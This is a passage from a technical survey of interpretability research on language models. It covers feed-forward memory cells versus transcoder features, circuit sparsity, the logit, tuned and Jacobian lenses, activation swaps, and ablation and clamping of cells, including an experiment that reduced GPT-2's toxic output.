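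Keeping only the ten most active cells raises the description score from 0.710 to 0.772, close to the score for the learned features. But those ten cells explain just 16% of the variance in the layer's output. That is far more than the roughly 0.1% they would explain if all 9,216 cells contributed equally and in unrelated directions, but most of the output still comes from the many smaller contributions. The comparison with the transcoder is also uneven, because the transcoder has about 89 units active at a time and was trained to reconstruct the output with them, whereas the model was not trained to work with only ten cells. Still, neither the full set of cells nor the top ten is both as faithful as the original layer and as easy to describe as the learned features.

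One of Ye's co-authors also looked at the top ten texts for 50 units of each kind, without knowing where they came from. He found a pattern in 14 of the raw cells, 18 of the top-10 cells, 15 of the sparse autoencoder's units and 27 of the transcoder's. Ye and colleagues emphasise that all four had about the same number of units (8 to 11) with a conceptual pattern, as opposed to a superficial one such as a particular word. That is fair, but superficial patterns are part of what the layer does, and the transcoder was clearly better at isolating them. The rater in Dunefsky and colleagues' study found patterns in 41 of 50 transcoder units, so the count also depends heavily on the rater and the model.

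### Circuits made of cells

One argument for learned features was that circuits, the sets of units that together produce a particular behaviour, would be too large to understand if they were made of cells. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be above 37. They kept only the few units of one layer whose activity varied most across the prompts. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder's features did better than the original cells, and matching them took far more cells. But a cell's activity can vary a lot without affecting the answer, so choosing cells this way may have put them at a disadvantage.

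In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead chose cells by their estimated effect on the output. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that require a singular or plural verb. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" rather than "has". They scored each cell by multiplying the difference in its activity between the singular and plural prompts by the gradient of the gap between the two verbs' logits. They computed this gradient with the non-linearities held fixed at their values for that prompt, which made the estimates more accurate than those of an older method.

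They then kept the highest-scoring cells and set all the others to their average activity. If $m$ is the average gap between the logits,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

so a circuit that preserves the whole gap scores 1. They also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit, which should bring the score close to 0. About 200 cells, counted separately at each token position, came close to both targets. The model has roughly 459,000 cells. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

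Arora and colleagues attribute the poor reputation of cells partly to earlier circuit studies, which often treated the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, rather than its cells, as "neurons". Bolukbasi and colleagues did much the same in BERT. Circuits made of these coordinates had to be about 100 times as large as circuits made of cells.

However, a small circuit doesn't show that each of its cells has a single meaning, because comparing two prompts that differ only in grammatical number cancels out whatever else a cell does. Arora and colleagues repeated the test without paired prompts and cells still did well, but they used the same task and the same four sentence templates.

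In their second case, Arora and colleagues found 257 cells with a substantial effect on the model's answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They sorted 23 that had meaningful descriptions into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These matched the groups that an earlier study had found in a different model with a cross-layer transcoder. For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, with the "Texas" group suppressed, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. So cells can reveal an intermediate step. But this explanation leaves out the other 234 cells, and they concede that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

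### Transcoder units that copy cells

Ameisen and colleagues had already compared their transcoder with cells and found that the cells did worse. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison only switched off cells below a threshold and did not trace circuits through them. Ameisen and colleagues say that cells can give useful insights, but they think the cross-layer transcoder's simpler circuits justify training it.

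Shabalin and Piotrowski, who did their work at Anthropic and in its fellows programme, tested the case for cells against 13 public transcoders and found a good deal of truth on both sides. Their main finding is that many transcoder units are near-copies of cells. To make the comparison, they had to give a gated cell a single key. When the gate is wide open, Swish is close to the identity and the coefficient is approximately

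$$m \approx (x \cdot g)(x \cdot u) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x \cdot (g+u))^2 - (x \cdot (g-u))^2\right]$$

It is therefore strongly positive when $x$ points along $g + u$ and strongly negative when $x$ points along $g - u$. They treat each gated cell as two units, one for each sign. They call a transcoder unit a neuron feature if its key and value both have a cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same cell.

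In the later layers of most of the models, neuron features make up about half or more of all transcoder activity. This does not necessarily contradict Ye and colleagues, who found that only 3% of the transcoder's units in Gemma-2-2B had a close match among the cells and 66% had none. They required a cosine similarity of 0.9, looked at a middle layer, and counted every unit equally. Neuron features are on average more than ten times as active as the others, so a small share of the units can account for much of the activity.

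The remaining units may not correspond to anything in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder's output and the layer's output respond to small changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features, which copy single cells, reached the same figure alone, while all the other units together reached only 0.05. So the transcoder reproduces the layer's outputs much better than its computation, and the part of the computation it does capture comes from the neuron features.

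They also trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points, expecting a real feature to appear in both. In a transcoder with 32,000 units, 9,800 had a match in the other run, and 78% of these were neuron features. With a million units, 22,000 had a match. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that wider transcoders add few stable features. But the number of matched units that are not neuron features rose from about 2,200 to 11,500, so wider transcoders find some stable features that the cells lack. These units are rarely active and account for about 3% of the activity.

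Some learned features are useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. For 76% of the phrases, the transcoder unit they selected was most active on the phrase itself, which was almost never true of the best single cell. Yet the cells scored 0.988 out of 1 on the probing test for the same phrases, which confirms that a probe can do very well with a unit that doesn't represent the property. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", three cells with several meanings were active, while transcoder units that combined two to four cells responded specifically to red.

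Their evidence that cells preserve a reduced model's predictions better than transcoders do is weaker than it first appears. Keeping only the most active cells worked badly until they trained a matrix to correct the layer's output. With that correction, the cells gave next-token probabilities closer to the original model's than the transcoders did, though they still reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. But the matrix was trained partly to match the original model's probabilities, while a standard transcoder is trained only to match the layer's output. A fair test would give the transcoder the same kind of correction.

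### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

A cell or a learned feature can be described by what activates it or by what it does to the prediction, and the two descriptions can differ. In the GPT-2 example about years, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoder units that respond to years in a certain range and promote the years after that range. Such a unit would seem to represent the years in the range if described only by its inputs, and later years if described only by its outputs. Neither description alone explains how the model compares years, because the comparison depends on the link between inputs and outputs. Ameisen and colleagues name many units for their outputs, such as "say DAG" for a unit that promotes the acronym "DAG".

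The automatic descriptions that Arora and colleagues relied on are based on what activates each cell. A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions per cell, and the one that best predicted the cell's activity was chosen. The most important cell in their "say a capital" group is described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", which covers when the cell is active but not what it contributes. To find out what it contributes, they multiplied its coefficient by factors between 0 and 2 on 50 questions about capitals. In most cases, changing this one coefficient could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

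Describing a cell's output by vocabulary projection would be quicker than such an experiment, but it would miss cells that affect the prediction only through later layers. Avrahamy and colleagues succeeded with merged descriptions that drew on both weights and texts, which is a good reason to use both kinds of evidence.

### Models built to have readable memories

An alternative to interpreting the memories of a finished model is to build a model whose memories are easier to read. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, argue that feed-forward layers are hard to interpret mainly because their input mixes the current token with everything that attention has added. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters in which every feed-forward layer receives only the token's original embedding $x^0$:

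$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)) + FF(\text{Norm}(x^0))$$

The layer's output for a given token is then the same in every context, so one can compute it in advance for the whole vocabulary and replace the layer with a lookup table. The largest model has 24 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which makes around 3 million stored vectors. These can stay in ordinary storage until the model needs them, which saves memory on the graphics card.

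With the lookup table, researchers can list a cell's coefficient for every possible input, so they no longer need to search a corpus for the texts that activate it. Jaiswal and colleagues grouped tokens by the cells they activate and found recognisable groups, including personal names, places and punctuation marks. But a token still activates many cells at once, so having a finite set of inputs does not give each cell a single meaning. Researchers would also still have to work out what the stored vectors do once attention in later layers has read them.

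The design also removes part of what made the original memories interesting, which was their response to context. Geva and colleagues' cell for unfinished time ranges could not exist in such a layer, because it depends on several earlier words. Attention has to handle everything that depends on context. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that the model performs worse than a conventional one. Their compromise, Flex-MemoryLLM, splits the feed-forward weights between layers that use the context and layers that use only the token. This narrows the performance gap, but the layers that use the context are as hard to interpret as before.

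Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma (2026), in *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)*, keep the context and replace the feed-forward layer itself. Each of their model's 16 layers has 128 learned vectors, called centroids, and a table of how strongly each centroid leads to each other one. The replacement works in four steps:

1. It compares the current vector with the centroids and gives the closest ones the most weight. The weighted average is the starting point.
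2. It follows the table from those centroids to get a weight for each possible destination.
3. It adds these weights to a second set of scores, which depend on the current vector, and applies softmax. The new weighted average is the end point.
4. It subtracts the starting point from the end point, rescales the difference and adds it to the residual stream.

We can therefore see which centroids a token moves between in each layer. The model has 82 million parameters and a perplexity of 36.6, compared with 26.9 for a conventional model with 103 million. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Some of the gap may come from size rather than design, because the conventional model is 25% larger.

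The table of connections may also explain less than it appears to. The weights from step 2 are probabilities between 0 and 1, so adding them before the softmax can change the odds between two destinations by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7. Training also penalises a centroid for concentrating its connections on too few others, and the target is equivalent to an even spread over about 55. At that target, a typical connection would have a weight of about 0.02 and change the odds by only 2%. The scores that depend on the current vector have no such limit, and they come from learned matrices that are no easier to read than an ordinary attention head's. When Zanarini and colleagues switched off the whole replacement layer, the model's text became extremely repetitive. This shows that the model needs the layer, but it does not separate the effect of the readable table from that of the other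 scores.

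## Reading token predictions from intermediate layers

A lens decodes everything that has accumulated in the residual stream up to a given layer, whereas transcoders and redesigned memory layers show what a single layer adds. The simplest lens applies the model's final unembedding to the intermediate vector. Geva and colleagues used it to measure how early a prediction settles. But training fits the unembedding to vectors from the last layer, so it may not decode earlier ones correctly. Later lenses try to correct for this, and they differ in how they replace the remaining layers.

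### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. With vectors written as columns and $x_\ell$ as the stream after layer $\ell$, it computes

$$\text{LogitLens}(x_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(U^{\top}\,\text{Norm}(x_\ell)\big)$$

The model's final vector is $x_\ell$ plus the outputs of all later layers. The logit lens therefore gives the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, where the decoded predictions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer.

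*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the logit lens works much less well on some other models. On a sample text, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In these cases, it mostly recovers the embedding that the residual stream started from.

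The logit lens is also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared this with the average of the model's final predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times as large as the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. A lens that overrates certain words on every text will rank them highly even when they are unrelated to the text.

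These failures have two likely causes. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, which the lens leaves out. The same information may also lie in different directions at different depths, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. They found that the pattern of variation in the stream changes gradually through the layers of Pythia 12B, and that a few dimensions with much higher variance than the rest appear early.

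### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens has a correction for each problem:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(U^{\top}\,\text{Norm}(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ can supply the average contribution of the missing layers, and the $d$ by $d$ matrix $A_\ell$ can translate the stream into the directions used at the last layer. Both were trained for each layer, with the model frozen, to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution. The lens wasn't trained on the true next word, because it could then have learned to predict words that the model doesn't. Training the lenses for all layers took under an hour on a machine with eight graphics cards.

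On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the network, and far less bias. The choice of lens also affects estimates of when a prediction settles. For Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found the layer after which the top answer to each test question stopped changing, then compared this with how late in training the model had settled on its answer. Questions that are harder to learn should need more layers, so one would expect a positive correlation. The correlation was stronger with the tuned lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On a task about whether two questions are duplicates, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. The settling figures for WikiLM and GPT-2 come from the simpler logit lens method and may also be off.

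Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens depends on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions in the stream that mattered most to the lens, set each one to its average value, and measured how much the lens's output and the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is good evidence that the lens isn't relying on information that the model doesn't use. But it does not show that the lens displays what the model has computed so far, and later work suggests that it often doesn't.

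### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the trained map with an average derivative. For each layer they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}_\ell(x_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(U^{\top}\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell x_\ell)\big)$$

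The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix that measures how much each entry of the final vector at position $t'$ changes with a small change in each entry of the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The average covers all positions $t$, all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if it stopped at the current layer, while the tuned lens estimates the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens identifies the words that the current vector tends, across many contexts, to make more likely, either immediately or later in the text.

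A small example shows how this changes the readout. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, "spider" has the unembedding vector $(1, 0)$ and "eight" has $(0, 1)$, and only one feed-forward layer remains. It has a single ReLU cell with the key $(1, 0)$ and the value $(0, 3)$. At 10% of positions the text is about a spider's legs and the stream is $(1, 0)$, so the cell has a coefficient of 1 and the final vector is $(1, 3)$. At all other positions the stream is $(-0.1, 0)$ and the cell is inactive. Leaving normalisation aside, these are the scores on the spider text:

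| | "spider" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned lens | 1 | 3 |
| Jacobian lens | 1 | 0.3 |
| Model's final logits | 1 | 3 |

The logit lens ignores the cell. The tuned lens can learn a map that reproduces the final vector exactly on both kinds of text, so it shows "eight" before the model has computed it. The Jacobian lens counts the cell's effect of 3 only in proportion to the 10% of positions where the cell is active, and still ranks "spider" first. (If the cell were active at half of all positions, it would score "eight" at 1.5 and also show the answer early.)

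The tuned lens in this example would pass the erasure test. Erasing the first dimension changes both its output and the model's, because both get "eight" from "spider". A lens can therefore depend on the same information as the model and still skip a step in the model's computation.

The Jacobian lens has an advantage over the logit lens because it accounts for operations that later layers perform on most texts, though the example doesn't show this. If an early layer writes "spider" in a direction that the unembedding can't decode, and later layers nearly always copy it into a decodable direction, the average derivative includes that copying.

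### How the lenses compare on hidden steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. One question required the model to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward.

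They then assembled six sets of prompts in which the model had to compute a known concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, and measured how highly each lens ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. It beat the logit lens modestly on two sets, including multi-step factual questions, and substantially on the other four, including multilingual prompts and arithmetic. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost none of the concepts on two sets. In those sets, the next token at the tested position was a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token was bound to fail.

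The ranking reverses if the goal is to predict the model's output. The tuned lens predicted the output best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. So the Jacobian lens is better for finding intermediate steps, but it would be the wrong choice for deciding when a model could stop early.

The comparison also showed why the tuned lens predicts well in early layers. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix $A_\ell$ was close to the identity, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text. This vector captures what the model tends to predict on average, so the tuned lens extracts little more information from the particular text than the logit lens does.

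Similar patterns appear in an open model. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applied the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to the 34-layer base version of Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens first showed continuations such as "been", "not" and "a", with "spider" and "legs" appearing only after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21, ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24, and then showed "legs" and "claws". This is only one prompt, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced open-source code and an online demonstration on open-weight models, which anyone can use to try others.

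### What the Jacobian lens misses

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens's output is as hard to read as the logit lens's. The excess kurtosis of its scores is close to zero, which means no tokens stand out from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether these layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or hold such content in a form that an average derivative taken across so many later layers fails to decode.

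One of their experiments examined this boundary without the lens. They took sentences that mention a country and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in varying proportions. In early layers, the stream at that position shifted gradually as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country until the mixture reached some threshold, then jumped to the other. The Jacobian lens becomes readable at about the same depth, so something in the model does change there. But the change could be the model settling on an interpretation, and it doesn't rule out nameable content in earlier layers.

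Another limitation is that the lens has only one direction per token. "Photosynthesis" is several tokens long in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens can show only the fragment "phot", and it shows "prompt injection" as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word, and averaged the stream vectors at those points. They then subtracted the overall average and adjusted for how the stream normally varies, which gave them one direction for each word, however many tokens it contains. On multi-step questions, this lens found long words about as often as short ones, while the Jacobian lens became much less accurate as words got longer. But the template lens sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does, because both methods are based on what the model is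 about to output.

Even with the right vocabulary, a list of words doesn't show how the words are related. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that the spider has eight legs or that there are eight spiders. Gurnee and colleagues report that some readouts in the middle layers make no sense to them, and they have not measured how often this happens.

The number of words in a readout can also mislead. To estimate how many lens directions are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues added directions one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction of the stream no more than a random direction would. The median count was about 25 in the middle layers, and together these directions explained no more than 10% of the stream's variance beyond what random directions did. Gurnee and colleagues relate this limited capacity to a theory of conscious access in the brain. Anthropic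 invited outside experts to comment, and Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) objected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that reading out tokens may inflate the count, because several tokens can describe a single object or scene.

A later test supports the objection. As Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the lens's top 25 at any point, counting all the middle layers together, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. The model was evidently representing the category, and the lens showed this as dozens of separate animals, so an analyst who sees "shark" can't conclude that the model is representing sharks in particular. The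 commentaries also include a replication of some of the main findings on an open-weight model, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

### Lens directions and feed-forward weights

The Jacobian lens has a close mathematical connection to keys and values. Suppose a single ungated ReLU layer remains, as in the spider example, and leave normalisation aside. A small change in the layer's input affects its output only through the active cells, and each active cell contributes $v_i k_i^{\top}$ to the derivative. If cell $i$ is active at a share $p_i$ of positions, the average derivative and the resulting score for token $w$ are

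$$J = I + \sum_i p_i\, v_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad U_w \cdot Jx = U_w \cdot x + \sum_i p_i\,(v_i \cdot U_w)(k_i \cdot x)$$

The first term of the score is the logit lens. The second goes through every cell in the layer and multiplies how often the cell is active, how strongly its value promotes $w$, and how well its key matches the stream. The lens direction for $w$ is therefore

$$U_w + \sum_i p_i\,(v_i \cdot U_w)\,k_i$$

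which is the token's own unembedding vector plus a weighted sum of keys. Cells that promote the token pull the direction toward their keys, and cells that suppress it push the direction away. With more layers remaining, attention and longer chains of cells contribute as well.

A Jacobian lens partly addresses the doubts about vocabulary projection in lower layers, because it takes into account what later layers typically do with a value. One can also apply it to a key to see which words the model would tend to produce if the residual stream pointed in that direction.

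Gurnee and colleagues did this with transcoder units. In one, the key gave "water" in several languages together with common French words such as "avec" and "dans", while the value gave "eau", the French word for water. These two lists alone show that the unit turns the concept of water into "eau" when the context is French. Another unit was active when the sum of two numbers ended in 95. Its key matched numbers ending in 5 and numbers whose last two digits were close to 95, and its value promoted numbers ending in 95 while suppressing nearby ones. Both units seem to combine two conditions, much like the "double checking" cells that Gerstner and Schütze found in OLMo. However, Gurnee and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method and don't say how many units are as clear.

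They also measured how feed-forward layers respond to lens directions in general. They fed the next layer one direction at a time, all of the same length, and compared the length of its output with the typical length for a random direction. In the middle of the network, the output for lens directions was roughly 10 times as long. The values of individual cells in the preceding layer produced about the same response as random directions. The tenfold difference is smaller than the factor of about a hundred that Anthropic gives for how much more densely lens patterns connect to some parts of the network.

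Gurnee and colleagues also compared individual cells with sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how sharply the lens tied each one to a few tokens, drew equal samples from six bands of the ranking, and found the sampled feature that best matched each cell's key. If the matches were spread evenly, each sample would get about 17% of them. In the early part of the middle layers, the features most closely tied to tokens got up to 42%, and the bottom half of the ranking got 6%. The ordering was the same for values, but it was strongest in the later part of the middle layers.

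This suggests that many cells in the middle of the network respond to directions linked to nameable concepts, and that cells in later layers write in such directions. The second point is consistent with Lad and colleagues' finding that prediction neurons are most common late in the network. The weak response to single values also fits the evidence that cells act in combination, since the next layer seems to respond strongly to directions that many cells build together.

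But some of the result follows from how the lens is defined. A lens direction is partly a sum of the keys in later layers, so we should expect those layers to respond to it and those keys to resemble it. The second comparison has the same bias because it sorts the features by their lens scores. A stricter control would pass random output directions, instead of the unembedding vectors, through the same average derivative. If feed-forward layers responded just as strongly to the resulting directions, the large response would come from the derivative and not from any connection to words. Separately, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their test feeds each direction to the layer by itself, while in actual use a layer's response may depend on what else is in the stream.

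### Direct logit attribution and erased outputs

A lens decodes the whole residual stream, so it can't identify which component promoted a given token. Direct logit attribution measures each component's contribution separately, but like the logit lens, it ignores how later layers respond to what it decodes.

Suppose an attention head in layer 1 adds a vector that raises the logit of "tea" by 4, and a feed-forward layer in layer 3 subtracts three-quarters of whatever is in that vector's direction. Direct logit attribution assigns +4 to the head and −3 to the feed-forward layer. The sum is correct, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 1, because the feed-forward layer then has nothing to subtract. The attribution also makes the feed-forward layer appear to suppress "tea" specifically, when it reduces anything in that direction.

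In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Dao and colleagues found this pattern among attention heads. Feed-forward layers probably do something similar, since Oh and colleagues, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan, found cells that weaken the directions they read. Erasure could therefore be widespread, in which case a large attribution to an early component may mean little.

A logit lens between layers 1 and 3 would make the same mistake and show "tea" with a logit of 4. The Jacobian lens would correctly show 1, because a change of 1 in that direction changes the final logit by only 0.25. But this works only if the erasure happens on nearly every text. If layer 3 erased "tea" on half of all texts, the average derivative would be 0.625 and the lens would show 2.5, while the true value would be 1 on half the texts and 4 on the other half.

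### Decodable information and used information

A lens can show that the stream contains information about a word, but testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the stream. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the Jacobian lens showed "Soccer", and the model named soccer. Anthropic points out that this readout might be like a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the stream along the lens direction for "Soccer" with an equally large part along the direction for "Rugby", and the model then named rugby.

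The next step was to check whether lens directions are special, or whether any direction linked to the concept would do. For each concept, they recorded the stream just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector in two. The lens component was the best approximation they could find by adding up positive multiples of 16 lens directions, and the remainder was everything else. The lens component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They repeated the swap with each part, always choosing a new item that was not among the model's ten likeliest answers:

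| What they swapped | New item among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Pure lens directions | 88% of trials |
| Lens component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The difference is large, but two features of the test exaggerate it. First, all the changes were rescaled to the same size. A component with 6–7% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so the rescaling made it nearly four times as strong relative to the remainder as it is in the original vector. The figures therefore don't show how much each part contributes at its original strength. Second, lens directions are defined as those that make a word more likely on average. Taking them out of a vector removes much of what would make the model output that word, so the remainder was likely to do badly on this test.

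Questions with a hidden step are a better test, because the swapped concept is not the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the new concept's answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap works only because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8".

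Gurnee and colleagues also split the vectors for these hidden concepts, using 90 questions. They built each vector from prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. The lens component accounted for 10–15% of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of questions, about the same as swapping pure lens directions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, far more than in the naming task, but on only 6% when they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values throughout the network. So the remainder carries usable information about the concept, but it seems to act mainly by causing later layers to write the concept in lens directions.

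The swaps are less reliable on a wider range of tasks. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to several related questions, for example replacing "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The swap produced the matching answer in 42 of 48 cases for countries but in none of 48 for number words. Across four categories it succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, and doubling its strength raised that to 101. Failures were most common where the original concept was already weak in the lens. The number words may have failed because the model represents small numbers in directions that don't match their tokens, or because it calculates with them in a way that this lens can't detect.

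The clearest case of information that can be decoded but isn't used is the language of a passage. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and then had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changed language partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout about equally often in all four tasks. Replacing it with "French" changed the answers in the first two. For example, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected sentences in another language, so the readout had almost no causal role in those two tasks. However, the study used only eight passages, and the swap covered only the tokens of the question. The model could still have drawn on the unaltered passage when it continued the text,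 so the result doesn't show that the lens direction for "Spanish" plays no part in writing Spanish.

Conversely, the model can use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties at every position had no effect on where the lines broke. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The count must have been available in both cases, but only the second task put it in a form that the lens could read. The model may therefore still use a word that is missing from a readout.

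## Changing activations to test what a cell or layer does

To find out what the model would have done without a given vector or cell, researchers change the activation and let the rest of the model run. Lenses and vocabulary projections do not show this.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a browser tool built for people with no background in the field. When the logit lens is applied to the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, it ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying this vector into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The vector is therefore enough to determine the city, although the lens ranks the country higher. But it contains everything the model had computed at that position by layer 20, so finding which layer or cell supplied the city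 requires changing smaller parts of the activations.

### Ablating and clamping a cell

An ablation has three steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record the output.
2. Run it again on the same text, but overwrite one component's output with a neutral value. For a memory cell, this means overwriting its coefficient.
3. Compare the two outputs.

Zero ablation uses zero as the neutral value, mean ablation uses the component's average over many texts, and resample ablation uses its value on some other text. The choice can change the result. In the earlier example, cells A and B together make "soup" the top token. Suppose that B has a coefficient of 1 on 60% of texts and 0 on the rest. These are the logits after various changes to B:

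| Change to B | Coefficient | "tea" | "coffee" | "soup" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | soup |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | tea |
| Mean ablation | 0.6 | 4 | 2.8 | 4.2 | soup |
| Clamping | 3 | 4 | 10 | 9 | coffee |

Zero ablation shows that the answer "soup" depended on B, although B's own top token is "coffee". Mean ablation leaves "soup" as the top prediction, because B's average contribution is enough to keep it there. Resample ablation gives "tea" 40% of the time and "soup" 60% of the time.

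Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. ReLU cells are an exception, since an inactive cell has a coefficient of zero. An attention head or a whole layer may never output zero, so zero ablation can put the model in a state it never encountered in training. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, recommends zero ablation only when there is no second prompt to copy activations from.

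Clamping means fixing a coefficient at a chosen value, and amplifying means multiplying it. In the example, B helps make "soup" the top token at its usual strength, but any coefficient for B above 2 makes "coffee" the top token. Clamping therefore shows what a cell can do at a given strength, which may differ from what it does when the model runs normally.

### Clamping ten cells to reduce toxic text

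Geva and colleagues used clamping in their 2022 study to test the promotion account. They reasoned that if feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting words, turning on cells that promote harmless words should make GPT-2's text less toxic. They searched the top 30 tokens of every value for words such as "safe" and "peace" and picked ten cells by hand, which took less than five minutes. The ten cells are in layers 14 to 23. One promotes "peaceful", "stable", "healthy" and "calm", and another promotes "thank" and "apologies". Geva and colleagues then set all ten coefficients to 3, which is high for this model.

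Geva and colleagues also chose ten cells automatically, by scoring each value's top 30 tokens with Perspective, an online service that rates the toxicity of text, and drawing at random from the cells with very low scores. They compared both sets with two existing methods. Self-debiasing lowers the probability of words that become more likely when the prompt encourages toxic text, and a word filter blocks a list of banned words.

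The test used 1,225 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic completions. The model continued each one by 20 tokens, and Perspective rated the result:

| Method | Toxic completions | Threats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 58.5% | 16.4% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked cells | 30.8% | 6.0% | 25.3 |
| Ten automatically chosen cells | 52.7% | 13.3% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 7.8% | 23.9 |
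| Word filter | 46.9% | 16.3% | not reported |

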